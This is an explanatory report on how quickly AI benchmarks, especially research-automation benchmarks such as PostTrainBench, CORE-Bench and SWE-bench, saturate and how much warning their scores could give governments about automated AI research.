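# How much warning new AI research benchmarks give governments before models saturate them

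## Why governments might use a benchmark as a warning

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks cover school subjects or programming. In recent years researchers have also built research-automation benchmarks, whose tasks are parts of AI research, such as reproducing a published paper, engineering a model or running experiments. A government worried about AI taking over AI research could pick one of these benchmarks and start acting when a model reaches a chosen score. But scores can climb quickly. Once the best models are near the top of the scale, the score no longer shows further progress, and the benchmark stops being useful as a warning.

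### One task, step by step

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on a real part of making a chatbot. A language model that has had only its first round of training, called a "base model", can continue a text but is poor at answering questions or following instructions. Developers fix this with further training, called post-training. In each task, the agent gets a small base model, a test to prepare it for, internet access, and ten hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. It gets no starter code or training data. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools, run code and work in steps.

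In one run, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, working in the scaffold Claude Code, had to prepare Google's small model Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a test of completing short Python functions. Before training, Gemma solved none of the 20 problems the agent tried it on. The agent searched the web for training data and wrote a training script, with a filter to keep out HumanEval's own problems because the rules forbid training on the test. Its first attempt used 203,178 examples and timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the training finished. A missing configuration file then broke the evaluation. The agent downloaded the file, and Gemma scored 28.7%. A last round of training on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model usage.

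Four base models and seven tests make 28 such pairings, and an agent's overall score is a weighted average across them. Each test's weight is inversely proportional to how much the models' own developers raised the score through post-training, so tests on which they gained little count for more. The base models average 7.5% without post-training, and the developers' post-trained versions average 51.1%. When Rank and colleagues published the benchmark in March 2026, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The later conference abstract of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent, and in November *TrainExplorer* (2026) listed 32.9% for Claude Code with the newer Opus 4.8.

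The developers used thousands of chip-hours and the agent had ten, but the developers were building general-purpose models, while the agent trained for one test at a time. Scores also depend heavily on the scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one.

### What it means to approach the ceiling

Headroom is the distance between the current best score and the highest score a benchmark can register. On some benchmarks that maximum looks obvious. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can rebuild 20 AI papers without the original code. It grades their attempts against 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, so a score of 100% means meeting every one. The best agent at release scored 21.0%, which nominally leaves 79 points of headroom.

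In practice the ceiling may be lower. Starace and colleagues do not expect even the papers' original code to earn a perfect score, because it is often incomplete or buggy. In their human baseline, people with or studying for a PhD in machine learning reached 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts. On PostTrainBench, the official versions' score of 51.1% is a reference point that agents can pass. One agent brought Gemma to 89% on a test of calling software functions, against 67% for Google's own version.

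Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are approaching the ceiling suggested by the results. That ceiling may be below a perfect score. Matching human performance is not enough, because models can pass the human baseline and still differ clearly from one another.

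Closely bunched scores don't by themselves show that a benchmark is saturated. If the top models score about the same but well below the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call the benchmark stagnant, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. PostTrainBench looked rather like this in March 2026. Its four best agents scored between 20.2% and 23.2%, and repeated runs of the same agent typically varied by about two points, so their order meant little. But all four scored less than half as high as the official versions, so a government would have been wrong to treat the benchmark as saturated.

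### Why governments would want notice

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation of this work ranges from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of AI systems doing everything. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, arranges the work on a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by experiments, ideas, and the strategy and leadership of whole research programmes. Preparing Gemma for HumanEval is mostly engineering and experiments, the two lowest rungs.

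If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, each generation could bring the next one sooner, and capabilities could advance faster than legislatures and agencies can respond. In the extreme case, an "intelligence explosion" (a phrase the computer scientist I. J. Good coined in the 1960s), the process would sustain itself without human help. Toner and colleagues describe two sources of danger that grow with the degree of automation: people understand and control less of the research, and they have less time to notice and respond to a dangerous capability. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concludes that governments must prepare in advance.

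How likely any of this is remains in dispute. The workshop's participants had several different pictures in mind:

- Automation compounds, and researchers' productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold and beyond.
- Automation spreads, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next, and progress fizzles out.
- AI takes over coding and experiments while the remaining human tasks hold back the whole process.
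- Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

Toner and colleagues found that new evidence may not settle the dispute, because each side can explain away results that contradict its view. For example, if a model is clumsy with a mouse and keyboard, one side sees a basic limit, while the other sees a software problem that has yet to be fixed.

Interviews with researchers also leave open whether automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample is small and probably tilted towards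 people who take the idea seriously, since the interviewers invited 182 researchers and found some participants by searching for papers on the subject. Measurements were also mixed. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, by August 2026 Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its newest models had moved to a steeper trend, while the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up.

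A government has reason to want early notice even if it thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely, because much of the change could happen out of sight. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously inside companies but has few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside them. Late notice can also lead to bad policy. IFP expects that if serious harms appear before anyone has prepared, the public will demand action and governments may resort to blunt measures such as broad bans on data centres.

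Benchmarks appeal as a warning because their scores can rise before companies start using a new capability. Toner and colleagues point out that companies must have a capability before they can adopt it. Hiring and spending change only after adoption, and companies may keep those figures private. Benchmark results are also relatively cheap to produce, and developers often publish them. But according to Chan, Padarath and colleagues, benchmarks leave out much of what makes research hard, such as vague goals and coordination across projects. A rising score can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

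### Four dates and a test

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support the development of tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP's version of the idea is to work out beforehand which research activities would be dangerous and at what threshold, and to shift resources away from them only if someone crosses it. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about regulatory "red lines" of this kind, limits that should trigger a big response, though almost all favoured transparency.

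A government can use a benchmark score as an alert level by deciding in advance to start acting when a model reaches that score. Whether the alert comes early enough depends on four dates.

1. **Release.** The benchmark's makers publish it.
2. **Alert level reached.** A model attains the chosen score for the first time.
3. **Saturation.** Top scores sit near the ceiling and no longer separate the best models.
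4. **Capability arrives.** An AI system can do the thing the government is worried about, for instance run AI research without human researchers.

Release comes first. The capability may arrive before or after saturation. Four lengths of time follow from these dates.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | From release to saturation |
| Warning time | From the alert level being reached to the capability's arrival |
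| Usable warning | Warning time minus the delays before the government knows that a model has reached the alert level |
| Response time | From the government's decision to act to the day its measure takes effect |

A warning suffices only if

usable warning ≥ response time.

The test assumes that the government decides as soon as it knows, which is the reason to fix the alert level in advance. If ministers first argue for six months about whether the score means anything, those six months must also be subtracted from the usable warning.

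Suppose, with invented dates, that a benchmark comes out in January 2027, a model reaches the alert level in October 2027, the benchmark saturates in July 2028, and the capability arrives in October 2029. The benchmark's lifetime is 18 months, and the warning time is 24 months. If the government learns of the score four months late, it has 20 months of usable warning. An agency rule that takes 12 months would take effect in time, but a statute that takes 30 months would take effect ten months too late.

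A lower alert level gives governments more warning time but causes more false alarms. On PostTrainBench, an alert level of 20% would have been triggered by March 2026. But Rank and colleagues found that the base models average 18.1% with no post-training if the prompt includes a few worked examples, so a score of 20% is weak evidence that an agent can do a researcher's job. Setting the level at 51.1%, the score of the models' official versions, would make an alert stronger evidence but leave governments less time to respond.

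The fourth date depends on which capability the government has in mind. Toner and colleagues distinguish the automation of AI research from large effects on the rest of the world. Some of their participants expected the effects to lag behind the automation, because AI systems might need new data or slow trial and error before they could do much in other fields. A government that mainly fears those effects might have more time than one that fears being unable to follow the research.

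Saturation and the arrival of the capability are separate events. If the capability in the invented example arrived earlier, in April 2028, and the other dates stayed the same, the benchmark's lifetime would still be 18 months. But the warning time would drop to six months and the usable warning to two, so even the agency rule would come too late.

A benchmark could saturate before or after the capability it is meant to warn about arrives. A benchmark made of engineering tasks could saturate while AI systems still choose research directions badly, and Toner and colleagues warn that evidence about the highest-level research skills may appear only shortly before full automation. In the other direction, a system that matched PaperBench's human baseline would score less than half the maximum, yet thousands of copies of it might already be enough to change how fast a company's research moves.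 The lifetimes of old benchmarks are known, but nobody can measure a warning time until the capability has arrived. Lifetimes can therefore serve as estimates of warning times, though they may be too long or too short.

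## How benchmark lifetimes are measured and how they have shortened

A benchmark's lifetime runs from its release to its saturation. The release date is usually easy to find, but the saturation date is harder to determine because researchers define saturation differently, and the choice of definition can move the date by years.

### Three ways to date the end

The best-known chart of benchmark lifetimes compares models with people. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, plotted scores on six benchmarks over time to show when models caught up with the human baseline. The tests had different scoring rules, so they put the results on a common scale, with the starting score at −1 and the human baseline at 0. Contextual AI, an AI company, published an update by Kiela and three co-authors in 2023 that gives the formula:

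scaled score = (X − human baseline) / |starting score − human baseline|

X is a model's result, and the starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. By this definition, a benchmark's life ends when the scaled score reaches 0.

GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, came out in 2018. The best model scored 70.0 at launch and 83.9 on 24 May 2019. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured a human baseline of 87.1. The scaled score that day was (83.9 − 87.1) / (87.1 − 70.0), or about −0.19. In a little over a year, models had closed about four-fifths of the initial gap to the human baseline.

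Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition of a yearly survey of the field, uses a simpler scale that divides the best model's score by the human baseline. On that scale, GLUE would start at 80% and reach 96% by May 2019, so its first-year gain would look much smaller. Both scales give the same end date because both use the same human baseline.

The date when models passed the human baseline on GLUE depends on who set that baseline. Nangia and Bowman used non-experts, who learned each task from short instructions and 20 examples, and they call their estimate conservative. Trained linguists might have scored higher, which would have made GLUE's lifetime longer. SuperGLUE, the harder benchmark that followed GLUE in 2019, has less consistent baselines. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), researchers averaged individual people's scores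 for one of its tasks, but pooled several people's answers by majority vote for another. Pooling tends to cancel out individual mistakes, so a model might have to beat a typical person on one task and the majority answer of a group on another.

Akhtar and colleagues check whether the top scores have bunched near a ceiling, without using human baselines. Scores bunch because models solve the easy questions first. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that researchers can then no longer use those questions to tell which model is better, and that the share of questions that still separate the models shrinks as the benchmark ages. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* recommends larger tests because a small one may have too few useful questions left to detect a real difference.

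Whether ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, appears saturated depends on the measure. *Dynatask* (2022) dates its saturation to several years after its 2009 release. But *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) uses ImageNet as its example of continuous growth, with the best score rising steadily in data up to mid-2022.

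A third approach is to treat a benchmark's life as over when its makers say it is. A little over a year after GLUE's release, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), a group that included most of GLUE's makers, wrote in *SuperGLUE* that GLUE had "limited headroom" and offered SuperGLUE as a harder successor. Such declarations are easy to date, but their timing also depends on when the makers have a replacement ready, and some benchmarks fall out of use without any announcement.

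Some researchers treat a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches a fixed score, which is 80% in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025). This rule is easy to apply, but 80% may leave plenty of room for improvement on one test and almost none on another with many faulty questions.

GLUE's lifetime is nearly the same whether its end is set by the human baseline or by its makers' declaration. The end date depends more on the measure used for MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020 that covers subjects from history to genetics. The scores and dates below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

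| What ends the benchmark's life | When it happened to MMLU | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches 80% | By 2023, when GPT-4 had scored 86.4% | About three years at most |
| The top models bunch near the ceiling | 2024, when all of them scored between 88% and 93% | About four years |
| MMLU's lead author helps to publish a harder test | Early 2025 | More than four years |

The ceiling in the second row is about 93%, because roughly 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. The third row is weaker evidence than the GLUE example, because publishing a harder test is not the same as declaring the old one finished.

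A benchmark can also become too easy to measure the strongest models even if their scores have not bunched together. The evaluator METR estimates a model's time horizon, meaning the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In early 2026, METR's hardest tasks took people about 30 hours. When Claude Opus 4.6 started solving some of them, METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on the model's ability. Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. According to METR's Joel Becker, adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

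### The saturation index, step by step

Akhtar and colleagues also turn their definition into a number between 0 and 1, so that others can calculate it from a public leaderboard. The calculation has five steps.

1. Take the scores of the k best models, written as fractions. The default is k = 5. Call the best score s₁ and the lowest of the group sₖ.
2. Replace the number of test items, n, with a smaller "effective" number, n^α. The default is α = 0.5, which is a square root, so a test with 400 items counts as if it had 20.
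3. Estimate how much the gap between the two scores could vary by chance. This is the standard error of the difference:

   SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/n^α + sₖ(1 − sₖ)/n^α ]

4. Divide the gap by the standard error:

   R = (s₁ − sₖ) / SE

5. Convert the result into the saturation index:

   S = exp(−R²)

If the gap is small compared with the expected noise, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. If the gap is large, S is close to 0. Akhtar and colleagues label S "very low" below 0.01, "low" from 0.01, "moderate" from 0.3, "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9. They count a benchmark as saturated if S is 0.7 or higher.

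Akhtar and colleagues took the unusual second step because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full counts, the largest tests would have such small standard errors that they would rarely look saturated. Setting α = 0 would ignore test size altogether, so they chose 0.5 as a trade-off.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 92%. The table gives the index with the default setting and with the full number of items.

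| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of items | 20 | 400 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.078 | 0.017 |
| R | 0.39 | 1.72 |
| S | 0.86 (high) | 0.05 (low) |

Both columns use the same models, questions and scores, but the benchmark is saturated only in the first. When the best model scores 95%, the default setting gives an index of 0.7 once the fifth-best model is within about five points of it. With α = 1, the gap has to shrink to about one point. If the gap narrows gradually, the index could reach 0.7 much later with α = 1 than with the default setting.

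Reaching the index's cut-off of 0.7 is also much harder than failing the paper's 95% significance test. The top models differ significantly if R exceeds 1.96. In the right-hand column R is 1.72, so the difference between the two models isn't significant even with all 400 items, yet the index is "low". The index reaches 0.7 only when R falls to about 0.6.

The same happens with real benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. With α = 1 the index would be 0.14, even though the models have almost no room left to improve. Only 18.3% of the study's 60 benchmarks stay in the same category when α goes from 0.5 to 1, and 48.3% do when the top three models are compared instead of the top five.

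The order of the benchmarks changes much less, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. The index is therefore fairly reliable for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated. But measuring a benchmark's lifetime requires the date it crossed a saturation threshold, and that date depends on the settings. Anyone who publishes such a date needs to state α, k, the cut-off and the leaderboard. A government that used saturation as a regulatory trigger would have to specify all four in the regulation.

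The formula also leaves out half of the definition, because it measures how tightly the top scores bunch and uses the highest score so far in place of the ceiling. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to keep its questions out of training data, has an index of 0.99 even though the best models score only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that LiveBench is stagnant rather than solved, but its index still puts it in their "very high saturation" category. They give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation that a new kind of model can end.

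### The record since the 1990s

The chart by Kiela and colleagues covered the first six benchmarks below. SuperGLUE came later. The lifetimes are rough figures from *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* and *Dynatask*.

| Benchmark | Task | Released | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | Transcribing conversations | 1992 | More than 15 years |
| MNIST | Recognising handwritten digits | 1998 | More than 15 years |
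| ImageNet | Classifying photographs | 2009 | Several years |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Answering questions about a passage | 2016 | About a year |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The same, with some unanswerable questions | 2018 | About a year |
| GLUE | Nine language-understanding tasks | 2018 | About a year |
| SuperGLUE | Harder language-understanding tasks | 2019 | About a year |

Kiela and colleagues concluded that models had once taken decades to pass human performance but now routinely did so within a few years. The sources disagree on some figures. *Dynatask* gives only "several years" for MNIST and Switchboard. Kiela and colleagues write that GLUE saturated "within a year", but after slightly more than a year its best model was still 3.2 points below Nangia and Bowman's baseline. These differences are small compared with the drop from more than 15 years to about one.

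The 2023 update added newer language benchmarks, including MMLU. Contextual AI reported that SuperGLUE had saturated even faster than GLUE. Researchers responded with much harder tests and began to give models few or no worked examples instead of training them for each task. Scores then climbed slightly less steeply. By 2023 models had basically solved HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a described scene continues, but still had room to improve on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* republishes the figures, which cover only 12 benchmarks.

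Ott and colleagues cast a much wider net. They collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision from Papers With Code, a public repository of AI results. Only 1,935 of these, or 51%, had results from at least three different dates, so for almost half there was no real curve to study. Ott and colleagues then sorted 1,079 curves of record scores from 654 benchmarks by shape:

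- 460 rose fairly steadily.
- 378 came close to their highest value early and then levelled off.
- 241 stayed flat for a while and then jumped.

The curves in the second group may have levelled off because models saturated the benchmarks, because researchers lost interest, or because methods stopped improving. Ott and colleagues had no reliable ceiling for most benchmarks, so they compared each result with the best one so far. Their study therefore shows that early levelling-off is common, but it doesn't give a typical lifetime. They also required at least five results spread over at least a year, which would exclude a benchmark that models solved in its first few months. More than a fifth of the curves, those in the last group, gave little warning before the jump.

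Some newer benchmarks have lasted longer than GLUE. MMLU's best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% with GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025. If a benchmark's lifetime ends when the top models' scores bunch together, MMLU lasted about four years. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, released in 2024 with ten answer options per question, may have saturated faster. Stanford HAI found that by early 2026 the top 15 models scored within just over four points of each other, all above 87%.

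Whether MMLU-Pro had saturated by then again depends on the definition. Its five best scores ranged from 88.6% to 91.2%, which, with 12,000 questions, gives a default saturation index of about 0.67, just under the cut-off. With α = 1, the index is practically zero, because a test that large can detect very small differences.

The *AI Index* chapter highlights describe tests meant to be hard for years as "saturated in months", but the chapter itself describes harder tests as often remaining useful for "only a few years". The highlights' main example is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many subjects, on which the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year. Lee gives a best score of 13.4% at its release in early 2025 and 44.7% in April 2026, which is fast progress, but the benchmark had not saturated by then. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*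 (2026) also describes a cycle that has shrunk from years to months, but the dated examples above fit the estimate of a few years better.

### Sixty benchmarks at one moment

Akhtar and colleagues made the most systematic count, using recent leaderboards to calculate the index for 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which large AI developers use regularly. Twenty-nine had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

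Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The trend with age was not statistically significant in this comparison, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together.

By this index, more than two in five of the recent benchmarks saturated in less than two years. However, 45.5% of the benchmarks over five years old were not saturated and could still separate models. Lifetimes therefore seem to vary enormously among popular tests.

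Survivorship bias may explain part of this. Benchmarks drawn from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports published between 2022 and 2025, and Deveci and Ataman found that developers tend to stop using a benchmark once their models score highly on it. A benchmark that saturated in 2019 may therefore have been left out, while an old one that stayed difficult was more likely to be included. If so, the older benchmarks in the sample make past lifetimes look longer than they were.

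Akhtar and colleagues also tested several popular ideas about how to make a benchmark last, including private test sets, which many researchers expect to help because models can't memorise unpublished questions. They found no measurable protection, but only four of their benchmarks were private. With so few, a single benchmark changes the private group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points, so the study could have missed a substantial benefit. The finding is a good reason not to rely on private test sets alone, but it is too weak to justify abandoning them.

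Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula. More items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same scores. A larger test can detect smaller differences, but this doesn't mean that models take longer to master the tasks.

Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of comparable age, although age differences between the groups make the comparison uncertain. Benchmarks with open-ended answers, which a model has to write out, were not clearly less saturated than multiple-choice ones.

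These results don't show whether benchmark lifetimes are getting shorter. Akhtar and colleagues examined benchmarks of different ages at a single point in time, but measuring a trend would require knowing when each benchmark became saturated. For example, it is unclear whether 42.9% is high by historical standards, because nobody calculated the same figure for benchmarks that were two years old in 2018.

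### Testing the claim that lifetimes have shortened

It is hard to dispute that benchmark lifetimes have shortened over the long run. MNIST and Switchboard lasted more than 15 years and GLUE lasted one, a gap too large for any plausible change of definition to remove. But the size of the fall depends heavily on MNIST and Switchboard, which date from a time when far fewer researchers were competing for high scores. The number of benchmarks in Ott and colleagues' data began to rise only in 2013. Lifetimes fell partly because, until the 2010s, a benchmark could go for years without researchers putting much effort into beating it.

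Benchmark lifetimes have not shortened steadily. By 2020 they had fallen to about a year for GLUE and SuperGLUE, but MMLU then lasted about four years. If lifetimes had kept shrinking at the pace of the 2010s, MMLU would have been saturated within months. Extending the trend from MNIST to GLUE in a straight line therefore does not reliably predict how long later benchmarks will last.

Starting scores account for some of this unevenness, because a benchmark's lifetime depends on how far models have to improve as well as how fast they do. GLUE started at 70.0, only 17 points below the human baseline. MMLU started at 43.9% (random guessing would give 25%), nearly 50 points below its effective ceiling. The set of mathematics problems that MATH-500 draws on came out in 2021 with a best score of 6.9%, and it took several years for scores to cluster near 99%.

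MMLU-Pro fits this pattern too. Models typically scored 16 to 33 points lower on it than on MMLU, so a model with 88.7% on MMLU would have started at about 56% to 73% on MMLU-Pro. That left much less room for improvement than MMLU had in 2020. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* advises benchmark makers to aim for a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. It also cites a more extreme suggestion from Ofir Press, a creator of the programming benchmark SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that a model three times as good would still score zero.

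Points are a crude measure of distance, though. The last five points on a test may be harder to gain than the first twenty, and Ott and colleagues note that the score a model would get by guessing differs between tests. On balanced questions with two possible answers, for instance, guessing gives 50%. A low starting score makes a longer life more likely, but it isn't enough to predict how much longer.

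Famous benchmarks also dominate the record. Ott and colleagues found that, among datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular fifth or so appeared in as many papers as all the rest together. Researchers compete hardest on popular benchmarks, so these might saturate sooner than obscure ones of equal difficulty. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link between citations and saturation after allowing for age, but all the tests in their sample are fairly well known. This bias may not matter much to governments, since a benchmark that could trigger regulation is unlikely to stay obscure.

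A more serious problem is that unsaturated benchmarks have no end date yet. If half of all benchmarks always lasted one year and the other half six years, every benchmark released in January 2018 would be saturated by the end of 2026, and their average lifetime would be three and a half years. Of those released in January 2024, only the short-lived half would be saturated, so the average completed lifetime would be one year. A chart of completed lifetimes would therefore show a steep decline even though benchmarks were lasting as long as before.

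Deveci and Ataman looked at 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. Models had passed 80% on 27 of them, and the other 25 had no end date yet. Fifteen of those 25 came from 2025 and eight from 2024. Deveci and Ataman write that models have surpassed nearly all benchmarks from before 2025, but by their own count ten of at most 37 were still unsolved. They expected models to saturate many of the remaining benchmarks within one or two years. If that happens, some benchmarks will have had short lives and others fairly long ones, but a list of finished benchmarks drawn up in 2025 would have contained only the short-lived ones.

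A fairer comparison would take all the benchmarks released in a given year, including those not yet saturated, and measure what share had saturated after 24 months. Repeating this for each year with the same definition of saturation would show whether the share was rising, but none of the studies above does so.

Separately, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability at about the time the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024. Other things being equal, faster progress would saturate a benchmark sooner. But this evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models to settle the question.

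The evidence supports a large fall in benchmark lifetimes between the 1990s and the late 2010s, but it doesn't establish a steady fall since then. A government choosing a popular benchmark today could reasonably plan for a lifetime of one to four years, with the shorter end more likely if models already score well at release. Even one year isn't guaranteed, since the 42.9% of recent benchmarks that had saturated may include some that lasted only months.

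## How long research-automation benchmarks have lasted

Research-automation benchmarks have a much shorter record than language tests, beginning in late 2023. Only two well-known ones, SWE-bench and CORE-Bench, have clearly saturated. SWE-bench is a programming test that covers only the engineering side of AI research, while CORE-Bench tests whether agents can rerun the code behind published papers. CORE-Bench has the clearer history because its makers kept a public leaderboard and announced when they considered it solved.

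### CORE-Bench

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science that came with public code and data. On the hardest of three levels, the agent receives the code and a short file of instructions. It has to install the right software, work out which command to run, and answer questions about the output, such as how accurate a neural network was at a certain point in its training. A task counts as solved only if the agent answers every question correctly.

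Siegel and colleagues chose papers for CORE-Bench that people could reproduce fairly easily. They started from 5,090 entries on CodeOcean, a website for sharing runnable research code, and kept only papers whose code ran in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command. They then reproduced each paper three times themselves. They did not score other people on the tasks, so CORE-Bench has no human baseline in the usual sense, but a score close to 100% ought to be possible.

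In September 2024 the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o running in a scaffold called CORE-Agent, solved 21.5% of the hard tasks. The Princeton team had made CORE-Agent by adapting AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, to the benchmark. In AutoGPT itself, GPT-4o solved only 6.7%. Agents often got stuck installing software. Raising the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task helped only slightly, lifting GPT-4o from 26% to 31% on a separate set of practice papers.

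The team's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives the scores in between. Its dates are the models' release dates, so some scores became public later than the dates in the table.

| Model | Released | Best score in Princeton's scaffolds | Score in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 21.5% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 37.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 33.3% | 46.7% |
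| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Progress in Princeton's scaffolds seemed to stall in the second half of 2025. Opus 4.1 solved 51% of the tasks, and the next two Claude models did worse. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The team spent three days checking his results and published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* on 3 December 2025, fourteen and a half months after the benchmark's release.

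One of the two causes of the final jump was a change of scaffold. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%, and the team was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have started to hinder stronger ones. However, Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent.

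Corrected grading then raised the score from 78% to about 95%. The automatic grader accepted a numerical answer if it fell within a range based on the team's three reproductions. When all three gave the same number, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers over tiny rounding differences. Some questions were also vague enough to have more than one valid answer. After checking by hand, the team marked eight tasks as correct and removed another because its dataset was no longer online.

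These faults dated from 2024 but hardly mattered while agents were solving a fifth of the tasks. Opus 4.5 exposed them by solving problems in valid ways the team had not foreseen. The team concluded that automatic grading had worked for roughly the first 80% of the benchmark, and that people needed to check the rest.

The team had also planned to open a second, private set of papers once an agent passed 80%. Opus 4.5 scored 78% under automatic grading, and only the manual check showed that it had passed the threshold.

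If a government relying on the leaderboard had set its alert level at 50%, the alert would have come with the release of Opus 4.1, at most four months before saturation. At 52% or higher, it would have come only in the week the benchmark was declared solved.

### SWE-bench

SWE-bench asks agents to fix 2,294 real problems that users and developers reported in open-source software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the best model at the benchmark's launch in late 2023, Claude 2, solved about 2%. Siegel and colleagues noted that by September 2024 agents had passed 30%, while language models without a scaffold were still below 5%. In April 2026, about 30 months after the launch, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9%.

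Clark puts the 2% and 93.9% scores on one curve, but they may come from different sets of tasks. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of tasks that people had checked were solvable. Developers usually report scores on this version. If the 93.9% is a Verified score, part of the rise came from removing bad tasks.

In February 2026, before Mythos Preview came out, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). By that judgment, the benchmark lasted 18 months.

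Scores near the top had also become hard to interpret. In early 2026 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 was about a percentage point ahead of the newer Opus 4.6 on the SWE-bench leaderboard. The leaderboard used the same system prompt for every model, so it didn't measure how well each model could do with a prompt written for that model.

Memorisation probably doesn't explain all of the later progress on SWE-bench. *Section 6*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, states that the model's SWE-bench results held up after Anthropic filtered out problems it might have memorised. But this filter doesn't remove problems whose tests reject correct code. SWE-bench lasted between 18 and 30 months, depending on the version and on who judges when it stopped being useful.

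### MLE-bench

OpenAI's MLE-bench came out only a month after CORE-Bench, but its scores rose much more slowly at first. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 old competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning model. The score is the share of competitions in which the agent does well enough for at least a bronze medal. In a competition with 1,000 or more teams, that means finishing in the top 10%.

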